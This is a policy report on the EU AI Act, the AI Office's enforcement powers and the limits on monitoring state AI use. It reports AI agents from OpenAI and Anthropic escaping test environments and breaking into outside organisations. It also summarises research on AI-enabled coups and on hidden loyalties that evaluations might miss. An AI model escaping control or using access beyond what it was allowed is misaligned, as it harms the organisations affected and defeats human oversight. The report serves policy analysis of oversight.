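# The EU AI Office, the AI Act's national-security exclusion and the monitoring of state AI use

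## The AI Act, its supervisors and what monitoring state AI would require

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. A second regulation, the AI Omnibus, amended it in July 2026 and delayed several stages. The Act binds public bodies as well as companies. For example, a police force that runs face-recognition software can have duties under it, and so can the firm that sold the software. The Act does not cover systems that serve only military, defence or national-security purposes.

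The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces part of the Act through its AI Office. The Office can demand documents from the companies that develop the most versatile AI models, evaluate those models and impose fines. It has no mandate to monitor governments. But a government that wants to use AI to gain or keep power may well rely on the same models, and only the Office can enforce the Act's rules on their developers. How far the Office could independently monitor such governments depends on what the Act covers, which authority supervises each part of it, and how much information about state AI use reaches the Commission.

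### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs. Marcelin's *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. A system is the working product built around a model, with an interface, a data source and a purpose. The legal definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act. An AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems.

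The AI Act applies one set of rules to general-purpose models and another to AI systems, usually with a different supervisor for each. If a contractor connects a commercial language model to a police force's case files so that detectives can search them, the language model is a general-purpose model and the search tool is an AI system. Many state AI systems contain no general-purpose model. Software that matches faces against a database, for example, normally relies on a model trained only for that task, so the rules on general-purpose models don't apply.

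The Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and then places it on the market or puts a system into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public body can be either or both. "Putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use, so an interior ministry that writes its own risk-scoring software is both provider and deployer. The detectives' search tool involves three parties: the developer of the language model, the contractor who provides the tool, and the police who deploy it. The AI Office deals mainly with the model's developer, while the state's use of AI takes place at the deployer's end of the chain.

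### What the Act forbids and what it regulates

The strictest rules are bans, and several cover things a state might want to do. Nobody may use AI to score people on social behaviour over time if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life. Nor may anyone use it to predict from profiling or personality traits alone that a person will commit a crime, to build face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet or CCTV, or to sort individuals by biometric data in order to deduce their political opinions, religion or union membership. The police may not use live remote biometric identification (picking people out at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public places, except to search for missing people and certain victims of crime, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious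 cases.

The exceptions matter about as much as the bans. A crime-prediction tool is lawful when it supports a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban on biometric sorting does not cover categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

The Act allows high-risk systems under certain conditions. Some are safety components of regulated products, and the rest are used in sensitive fields listed in an annex, including policing, border control and welfare. Their providers must run a risk-management process, test the system, examine their data for bias and keep technical documentation. The Commission can add new uses within the listed fields, and one criterion it must weigh is an imbalance of power between the deployer and the people affected.

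A provider can exempt a listed system from the high-risk category by concluding that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for someone's assessment. The provider must document its reasoning, which national authorities can request, and register the system. A ministry that builds its own tool therefore decides, at least in the first instance, whether the strict rules apply. This looks like a weak way to catch a government that wants to avoid attention. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, which narrows the gap considerably because most tools for singling out individuals involve profiling.

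The category below high-risk covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots that must identify themselves as machines. The Act places few demands on the remaining systems. General-purpose models have separate rules, and the most capable carry extra duties because of "systemic risk", which includes large-scale harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition ties this risk to the model's capabilities, so a model does not enter or leave the category because a particular government has bought it.

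### Who supervises what

The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The Act gives it no separate legal personality and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. National market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for supervising AI systems. Their name comes from product-safety law, under which such authorities keep non-compliant goods off the market, and some of the difficulties described below come from applying product-safety enforcement to the conduct of states.

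Market surveillance authorities have considerable formal powers. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can obtain providers' documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to them. They report to the Commission every year and inform it of the measures they take. As Marcelin notes, a member state may have a separate authority supervise law-enforcement systems, so different bodies may check police software and recruitment software.

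The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions and agencies under the Act and can fine them under certain conditions. Each member state has also named bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as ombudsmen and data-protection authorities. These bodies can request documentation that the Act requires others to keep.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the AI Office should also supervise AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Omnibus did widen the Office's competence over AI systems, which moved the boundary between EU and national supervision. But a tool that a contractor or ministry builds on someone else's model fits neither description in the proposal, and this is a likely form for state AI.

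### When the rules apply

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reported that enforcement began on 2 August 2026 and gave the Omnibus's new dates for high-risk systems. The date for older general-purpose models comes from the Future of Life Institute's *The AI Act*, a guide that predates the Omnibus.

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
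| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models; deadline for member states to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office enforcement against providers of general-purpose models; transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual imagery or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
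| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in the listed fields, including policing and border control |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

The important date for state use is 2 December 2027. From that date, certain deployers must also assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights before they start using it, and send the results to the market surveillance authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Until then, a police force can use a system on the high-risk list without meeting the Act's detailed requirements, provided it complies with the Act's bans and with other law, especially data protection law.

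Many of the national supervisors are not in place either. In March 2026, Marcelin found single points of contact for eight of the 27 member states on the Commission's list. Each state needs to designate two authorities, a supervisor and one that approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. In June, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had designated both, twelve had partly done so and six had designated neither.

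*Ευρώπη* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, gives the latest count, from November 2026. Fifteen months after the deadline, sixteen of the 27 member states had not finished appointing an authority. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia had none, and the other ten had only a provisional decision that still needed formal approval. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has called on the Commission to open formal proceedings against the states that missed the deadline.

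The two most recent counts disagree about Hungary. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the nine states that have finished designating authorities, because a 2025 government decree appointed the Minister for Enterprise Development as market surveillance authority. The Commission may count only designations it has received and accepted, but neither source explains the difference.

Some governments would welcome the EU taking over supervision. Estonia's justice and digital affairs minister, Liisa Pakosta, responded to the Commission's criticism of her country's delay by arguing for a central EU oversight authority, according to ERR News' *European Commission demands Estonia quickly develop AI supervision framework*. She expected the necessary decisions only after the next parliament begins its term.

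### The state uses that matter most for political power

Most government AI has little to do with who holds power. Software that routes tax queries, for example, can be unfair or badly made without helping anyone stay in office. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar from the research organisation Forethought, explains what makes some uses dangerous. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI that can do their work would weaken this check. The paper identifies three routes: AI systems that are loyal to one leader, loyalties that somebody has hidden inside a system, and a small group's exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. This argument concerns what advanced AI would make possible, and no coup has yet tested it. It still gives monitors a usable criterion,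 which is to watch for uses in which AI replaces people whose cooperation a ruler would otherwise need, or makes opposition harder or riskier.

Armed force is the clearest example. Soldiers who refused to fire on crowds have helped end more than one regime, but an autonomous weapon will carry out such an order unless someone has designed it not to.

Surveillance and intelligence analysis matter before a crowd forms. A security service can collect far more messages and camera footage than its staff can review, so the number of analysts limits how many opponents it can follow. Software that sorts the whole collection lifts this limit. It also reduces the number of employees who know what the service is doing and might object or tell a journalist.

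The policing of protest relies partly on deterrence. If enough people stay at home because they think cameras will identify them later, a government does not have to arrest everyone at a demonstration.

All of these tools have ordinary, defensible uses. The face-matching software that identifies a demonstrator can also find an abducted child. A count of tools would therefore be a poor measure of state power. A monitor would have to know whom the state is looking for, on whose authority and for what purpose. The Act's scope makes this harder, because it covers ordinary policing but excludes purely military and national-security uses.

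### What a monitor would need

A monitor of this kind would regularly gather and publish evidence on whether AI is helping a government or a small group to concentrate power. It would need a legal mandate over how AI is used. Authority over a model's developer is a poor substitute, because the developer may not know what an agency does with the model.

It would also need some evidence from outside the body under examination. Self-reporting is already a problem with companies. Uuk reports that three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and called for the capacity to verify them. A secretive ministry would presumably be harder to check than a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. Complaints and leaks can help. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement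 of AI Act transparency rules* mentions a complaint tool and a confidential whistleblower tool among the means of reporting suspected breaches.

Existing authorities would find it hardest to meet the condition that a monitor be independent of the governments it watches. The law requires national authorities to act independently and impartially and to have adequate staff and money. But it leaves states wide discretion over whom they appoint, and Hungary's decree chose a minister. A minister may well be impartial about an unsafe toy, but it is much harder to see how one could be impartial about software that a cabinet colleague uses against the opposition.

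Technical skill is easier to supply. Several states have chosen their telecoms regulators as supervisors. These regulators know networks better than machine learning, but a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports both the AI Office and the national authorities.

Lastly, a monitor has to be free to publish its findings. If they go only to the government concerned, that government can ignore them, and voters, courts and journalists cannot act on them.

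Four questions help to compare state uses of AI: whether the Act applies, who supervises the use, what information reaches the Commission and what the public can learn. Live face recognition by the police is a useful example because the Act lays down a complete chain of reporting for it. The Act bans this use, with exceptions. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use (in urgent cases the police can start first and request approval within 24 hours), and the police must notify both the market surveillance authority and the data-protection authority. Those two authorities send the Commission annual reports, which include the number of decisions on requests for approval and their results. The Commission then publishes its own annual report from aggregated data, without sensitive operational details. The public could learn from that report how often courts had approved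 requests, but probably not where the police had used the cameras, for example at which demonstration.

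## What the AI Office can demand from developers of general-purpose models

The AI Office's strongest powers apply to the companies that develop general-purpose models. The Office first used them in August 2026, the month they took effect. The reports on live face recognition start at the other end of the supply chain, with the police force that runs the cameras.

The AI Office can use these powers to enforce two sets of duties. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content (Article 53). Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm (Article 55).

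### From a request for documents to a recall

The first formal power is the request for information under Article 91. According to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 91 AI Act*, the Commission may ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information and set a deadline, according to a legal guide on Mondaq, a platform for articles by law firms. The scope is broad but tied to the provider's compliance, so the Office could not justify a request by concern about a ministry's behaviour unless it could connect that concern to one of the developer's own duties.

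Informal talks often come before any request. The European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool of choice, and said this would not change in August. Such talks may well get answers faster than a formal procedure, but they leave outsiders much less to examine.

Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the provider's information is insufficient or the Scientific Panel has warned of a systemic risk, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). The Office can appoint independent experts for the evaluation. The provider must give them access through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) or other technical means, and the Office can also ask for the source code.

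Before August 2026 the Commission had to rely on what companies offered. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber in May. The Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times without getting access to its Mythos model, which had set off a debate about AI and cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly.

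A legal right of access solves only part of this problem. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report from October 2026, attributes months of delay in the EU's testing of Mythos to US export control orders. An EU official admitted anonymously that it could happen again. So a foreign government can delay an evaluation even when the developer is willing, which would be a particular problem for a monitor trying to examine that government's own use of the model.

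Article 93 contains the strongest measures. The Office can require a provider to comply with its duties or to reduce a systemic risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures are poorly suited to dealing with a single user because they affect every customer. Withdrawing a model because one interior ministry had misused it would also take it away from hospitals and newspapers.

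A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The drawback for a monitor is that the Commission may never have to establish in public what went wrong.

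### What a fine could cost

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed sum matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The fine the Commission announced against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, was about a tenth of that, at €890 million (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

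Commentators disagree about the maximum penalty for withholding information. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that ignore a request or refuse access to a model. The guide on Mondaq applies the full 3% to both. The higher figure is probably right, because the lower one comes from Article 99(5), which covers false information about AI systems, while Article 101 governs models. For Alphabet, the maximum fine would be roughly €3 billion at 1% and €9 billion at 3%. Under the lower maximum, a company with a serious breach to hide might find it cheaper to stay silent.

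These fines fall on the provider of the model. A government that buys access and then misuses it pays nothing under Article 101.

### Which risks the developers have to look for

The Act defines systemic risk in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives providers the more specific guidance they need. The Code is voluntary, and companies that sign it can use it to demonstrate compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act applies whether or not a company signs, but non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to give more detail.

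Five kinds of systemic risk appear in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026):

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control over AI
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

Neither concentration of power nor misuse by a government is on this list. The Commission presents the five risks as examples, so others can count too, and two of the five come close to covering these. A state propaganda campaign run on a language model could count as harmful manipulation, and mass surveillance of opponents threatens fundamental rights. The Act's definition also covers large-scale harm to society as a whole. There is therefore a reasonable legal argument that a developer should consider whether its model would help somebody seize power. The Office would have to make that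 argument itself, probably against a developer that has little desire to investigate its own customers.

Recent enforcement has had a different focus. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, said current risks centred on cybersecurity. She mentioned biological weapons and terrorists with access to advanced models as future risks, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

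The Scientific Panel of independent experts can draw the Office's attention to a risk it has overlooked. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel can request information and send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk at EU level. An alert gives the Office a ground for evaluating the model under Article 92, but the Office decides whether to do so.

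The panel is more independent than most of the system. Its members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms, and most work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The implementing regulation, in the excerpt on EUR-Lex, calls for public declarations of interest. But the experts also sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they could not freely publish what they learned. Their alerts concern models, so an expert who discovered that a security service was using an unremarkable model against journalists would have trouble describing this as a risk posed by the model itself.

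The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts during the year before the Office's full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, when two months of that year remained.

### The first requests, August 2026

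The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. This date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers and who saw the process from their side. The guide on Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but that cannot be right, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports Virkkunen saying that the Commission had used its new powers that week.

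The requests fell into two groups. One, on safety and security, went to developers of the most advanced models. The other, on copyright, went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies received requests on safety and about twenty on copyright. Euractiv and the Mondaq guide both report more than 30 for copyright alone, but AFP counted just over 30 requests in total by October, so the larger figure probably covers both groups.

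Virkkunen named no recipients in August. In October she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among those the Commission had questioned.

The safety requests matter more for state use. The Commission asked developers how they protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Along with the questions, the Commission sent guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

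Of these topics, the monitoring of use is the closest to what governments do with AI. A developer that checks for abuse has to decide what counts as abuse, and it may keep records of the accounts it has flagged or closed. Virkkunen said the Commission had asked how the monitoring works, but she did not say that it had asked what the monitoring had found or which customers the findings concerned.

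Mätzler reports that the documents were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about their legal force. According to the Mondaq guide, such requests are legally binding and companies can be fined for ignoring them. Euractiv reports that if a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and the company risks a fine only after that. The title fits Euractiv's account better.

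### What followed, and the dispute over testing

During the summer an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In separate tests, Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 14 October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over these incidents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, cites the same report, which the outlet had not independently verified, and adds that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the Office had found them insufficient. In a speech the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the Office had sent requests but named no company.

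"Investigation" may be too strong a word for this stage, because AFP describes the requests as a preliminary step that can lead to one. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of any further step, such as a compulsory evaluation, an order or a fine. This pace isn't unusual. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of its early cases under that law led to a fine in the first year.

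The incidents have also exposed a disagreement about whether the law applies before a model is released. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including the AI Act negotiator Brando Benifei, argue that this leaves Europeans unprotected while developers test their models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replies that the EU can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a provider loses control in a way that affects the internal market.

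The text supports arguments both for and against applying the exclusion. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a break-in at another company's servers has real-world effects. But the Act treats real-world testing as something a provider does under a written plan and for a set period, and nobody planned these break-ins. If a developer was testing a model it had already released, the exclusion seems not to apply at all.

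This question matters for political power because exclusive access to the strongest AI is one of the routes to a coup that Davidson and colleagues describe. A developer that kept its best model for itself would not have placed it on the market, so on the lawmakers' reading the Office could do little about how the developer used it. The Office should at least know that the model exists, because providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

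### The Omnibus and the Office's new power over systems

Articles 91 to 93 concern models. The original Act also gave the Office some supervision over systems whose provider had developed the underlying model, and the AI Omnibus greatly expanded this. Under the amended Article 75, in the text from Osborne Clarke, the Office alone supervises systems built on the same provider's model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and systems in very large online platforms or search engines, both of which the Commission had proposed to give it. A model and a system from two companies in one corporate group count as having the same provider.

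The rule for systems built on the same provider's model has four exceptions:

- systems related to products under the EU's product-safety laws, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure
- systems that law-enforcement authorities, border-management authorities or financial institutions provide, "insofar as those AI systems fall under Article 74(6)"
- systems for the administration of justice

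The third exception is oddly drafted. Article 74(6) deals only with financial institutions, so no police system can fall under it. Read literally, the condition would cancel the exception for police and border authorities. It makes more sense to apply the condition only to financial institutions, which leaves police and border systems outside the Office's competence, but a lawyer could argue for the literal reading.

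This exception is also narrower than it appears, because it covers systems that the police provide, not systems that others provide to them. A police force would need it only if it had developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, and few forces could do that.

The fourth exception covers the administration of justice but not democratic processes, although the Act puts both in the same entry in its list of high-risk uses. The Office still supervises systems intended to influence how people vote if one company made both the model and the system.

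The Office's exclusive competence applies to providers, and to a deployer only if it is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. This limit matters more for state use than any of the exceptions. If a developer builds an analysis tool on its own model and sells it to a ministry, the Office supervises the developer, while the national authority supervises the ministry's conduct. If a contractor builds the same tool on the developer's model, the Office can examine only the underlying model.

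Within its competence the Office now has powers that resemble those of a conventional investigator:

- It can act on its own initiative or on a complaint, and use its powers even before it formally opens an investigation.
- It can ask for information by simple request, which the company may decline to answer, or by a decision that the company must obey.
- It can inspect premises, remotely or on site. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not review whether it is necessary.
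- It can order a company to explain its system, give access to it and preserve data.

The Mondaq guide adds that officials can interview people during an inspection. A company that resists faces periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with an annual turnover of €300 billion, the maximum is about €41 million a day.

A new paragraph added by the Omnibus requires the national market surveillance authority to assist the Office when its work in a member state involves access to a public authority's data or AI system. The provision is evidently meant for cases in which an investigation of a company extends to a government's computers. But the Office would be working alongside a national authority that, in some countries, will be close to the government concerned.

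### What the Office's evidence would tell a monitor

The Office can obtain good evidence about what a model can do. Its evaluators could test, for instance, how reliably a model identifies political opinions in a large collection of private messages, provided that the Office could link the test to a systemic risk. A monitor could learn from the results which state uses had become practical and where to look next, although they would not prove that any government was using a model this way.

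The Office can also learn about a developer's safeguards, including whether it watches for abuse, how it secures the model and whether outsiders have tested it. An evaluation with access to the source code would be well suited to looking for secret loyalties, another of the routes in the paper by Davidson and colleagues. But it could miss a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions, and the Commission's list of risks gives evaluators no particular reason to look for one.

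The Office also hears about incidents early. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their break-ins before the news became public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For high-risk systems under Article 75, providers must report serious incidents to the Office, including breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. But these reports depend on the provider recognising an incident, and it may not recognise one when a ministry's use of AI goes exactly as the ministry intended.

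The detectives' search tool shows the limits of this evidence. The Office could find out from the developer how well its language model summarises case files and which requests it refuses. If the contractor uses the model through the developer's API, the developer may have records of the traffic, but these could identify only the contractor's account, not the police unit using it. If the model runs on the contractor's or the police's own servers, the developer may see nothing. In either case, the documents that Article 53 requires would not identify the people whose files the detectives searched, or show whether they were suspected burglars or strike organisers.

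The Office might close part of this gap by asking a developer for a list of its government customers. Article 91 could support such a request if the Office needed the list to check how the developer manages a systemic risk. The developer would probably object that its customers' identities are irrelevant to its own compliance, and could cite confidentiality clauses. Even with the list, the Office would still have to find out how those customers used the model.

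National authorities are a more promising source of information. If one of them cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model inside it, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information, and the Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. The Office also learns from each request that someone is examining a particular system. A national authority can also ask the Office under Article 75 to look into a provider, and the Office must say within four months whether it will act. Both routes depend on an authority that wants to investigate, so no requests will come from a country whose government has captured its supervisor or never appointed one.

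Companies that build on someone else's model also have their own channel for complaints about its provider. The public complaint tool covers providers of the systems that the Office supervises, and the whistleblower tool is meant for people who work with providers of systems or models. That includes employees of AI companies, but it does not obviously include a police analyst who objects to how colleagues use a tool that the force has bought, though the analyst could still write to the Office.

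Under Article 75a, the Office may use the information it collects about AI systems only for the purposes of the AI Act, so it could not build a general record of state surveillance from companies' files. It must publish its decisions on breaches and binding commitments under Article 75, including the names of the parties and any penalties, but it has no such duty for information that never leads to a decision. When asked in October what the Commission had learned from the companies so far, Regnier declined to give details.

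## The AI Office as part of the European Commission

A Commission spokesman answered that question because the AI Office is part of the Commission. Article 3(47) of the AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text, defines the Office as the "Commission's function" of helping to implement the Act and to monitor and supervise AI. The Act's references to the AI Office are references to the Commission. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to the Office, but "without prejudice to the powers of organisation of the Commission". The Commission could therefore probably split the Office up, or move it to another department, without a change to the Act.

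The European Parliament's negotiating position of June 2023 called for an independent EU body with legal personality. According to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post relaying a Euractiv report, negotiators scaled the plan down to an office inside the Commission with its own budget line. The office's degree of autonomy was still a sensitive subject within the Commission.

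The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) gave the Office few resources of its own. The Office belongs to DG CONNECT, the Commission's department for digital policy, and works under that department's annual management plan. Its officials came from elsewhere in the department, and the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays its operating costs. According to a footnote, the Office is not a "European Office" under the EU's financial rules, a status that would have given it its own budget line.

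### Who can stop or delay a case

The founding decision gives the Office the job of investigating possible breaches and "assisting in the preparation of decisions of the Commission". A serious case would start in one of its units, where officials would gather the evidence and write a draft decision. The draft would go to the Office's director, to the director-general of DG CONNECT and then to Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner. Other departments, including the Commission's Legal Service, would comment on it.

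The College of 27 commissioners would normally decide whether to impose a fine or order the withdrawal of a model. The commissioners decide by majority and share responsibility for the result. They adopt many decisions without a meeting, by circulating a draft that passes if no commissioner objects before the deadline. The College can also empower one commissioner or a director-general to take routine steps, so a request for information need not go to the full College.

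Everyone in this chain can slow a case down. A head of unit can give it low priority, and the director-general or Virkkunen can send it back for more work. Any commissioner can interrupt the written procedure by asking for a discussion, and the president controls the College's agenda.

One commissioner's objection can delay a Commission decision even after it is finished. According to press reports at the time, the Commission held back a fine on Google over its advertising technology in September 2025 after the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, objected. It imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later.

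The public would learn little about a case that ended early. If the Office opens proceedings over an AI system and finds no breach, Article 75c requires it to close them with a formal decision, which it must publish. The Act's rules on general-purpose models contain no such duty, and there is no public record of a case if the Office never opens proceedings.

### Staff and money

Published figures for the Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, mostly because they count different things. At the end of July 2026 a Commission official told Soares that the whole Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The rest, about half the staff, work on matters such as research funding and innovation.

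The lower figures each describe one of those two teams. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, two days before the official gave 38 for AI safety. Virkkunen had earlier told a member of Parliament that the safety unit had over 40 of the Office's more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). All three figures almost certainly describe the same unit, and the differences could come from departures or from whether the count includes temporary staff. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a combined figure of 71 for the two teams, one less than the sum of the official's numbers.

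The official told Soares that the Commission had only proposed 38 new posts for the Office, and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis likewise expected about 40 positions to open during 2027. Two other news reports overstated the expansion. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the Office as expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring companies, and Financial Express wrote that the EU had already added them. The safety team also already has 38 people, but this is a coincidence.

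Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter on verification, that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is larger than a comparison with the Office's 145 staff suggests. The two enforcement teams had 72 people between them, and would have about 110 if the Commission filled all 38 posts. Some of those people will work on AI systems, which the Omnibus added to the Office's duties, so fewer will be available for models.

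The EU's rigid salary scales make it harder for the Office to compete with AI companies for staff, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people had also left the Office for the British government's AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute started with £100 million, more than double the Office's €46.5 million.

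The Omnibus gives the Office some financial relief by letting it recover the cost of its work on AI systems from companies that broke the rules. Fines go into the general EU budget rather than to the Office, which removes one reason to suspect that it fines companies to pay its own staff.

All these staff supervise companies or promote AI. To monitor state use of AI in 27 countries, the Office would have to take people away from work that the Act requires.

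### The case for keeping it in the Commission

The usual legal argument against a separate agency comes from the Meroni doctrine, named after an Italian steel company. In the 1950s the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, let two private-law bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise imported scrap. Meroni challenged its bill. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an EU institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that courts can review, but not wide discretion to make policy choices, because those choices would then be made by a body without responsibility under the treaties.

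The Meroni rule restricts EU agencies less than it once seemed to. In 2014 the Court upheld the power of one agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to ban short selling in emergencies, because the law set precise conditions for using that power. The same agency supervises credit rating companies and can fine them. An AI agency could probably fine a developer for withholding documents. Deciding that a model is dangerous enough to withdraw from the whole EU market involves much more judgement, so Meroni would be a serious obstacle.

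The Commission can also take a member state to the Court of Justice for breaking EU law, which no agency can do. This is an advantage for a body that monitors governments, but it doesn't settle where the AI Office should sit, because the power belongs to the Commission as a whole. If the Office became independent, the Commission would keep the power and could use evidence that an agency sent to it.

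The AI Act also gives the Commission a power over national supervisors. If an authority restricts an AI system and another state's authority or the Commission objects, the Commission decides under Article 81 whether the restriction was justified. The Commission can therefore correct an authority that has gone too far, but it cannot use this power when an authority never acts against its own state's police, because there is no restriction to review.

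A simpler argument for placing the AI Office within the Commission is that DG CONNECT has enforcement experience. It also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, and its lawyers know how to build a case that can withstand a court challenge. A new agency would spend its first years recruiting staff and finding premises.

### Pressure from governments and trade partners

The treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, and governments have no vote on individual enforcement cases. But governments influence the Commission indirectly, because national leaders propose its president, each government puts forward a commissioner, and ministers in the Council have to agree to most of the laws it proposes and to the EU budget, which includes the 38 new posts. If the Commission exposed how a large member state's interior ministry used AI, it would probably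 need that government's support on something else within weeks.

Governments also get advance notice of some of the Office's work. The AI Board has one representative from each member state and, as Marcelin notes, only advises and coordinates. But the Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model, and must inform it before acting on an alert from the Scientific Panel. If the Office wanted to test a model because a member state's security service appeared to be misusing it, that state's representative would hear about the test before it began.

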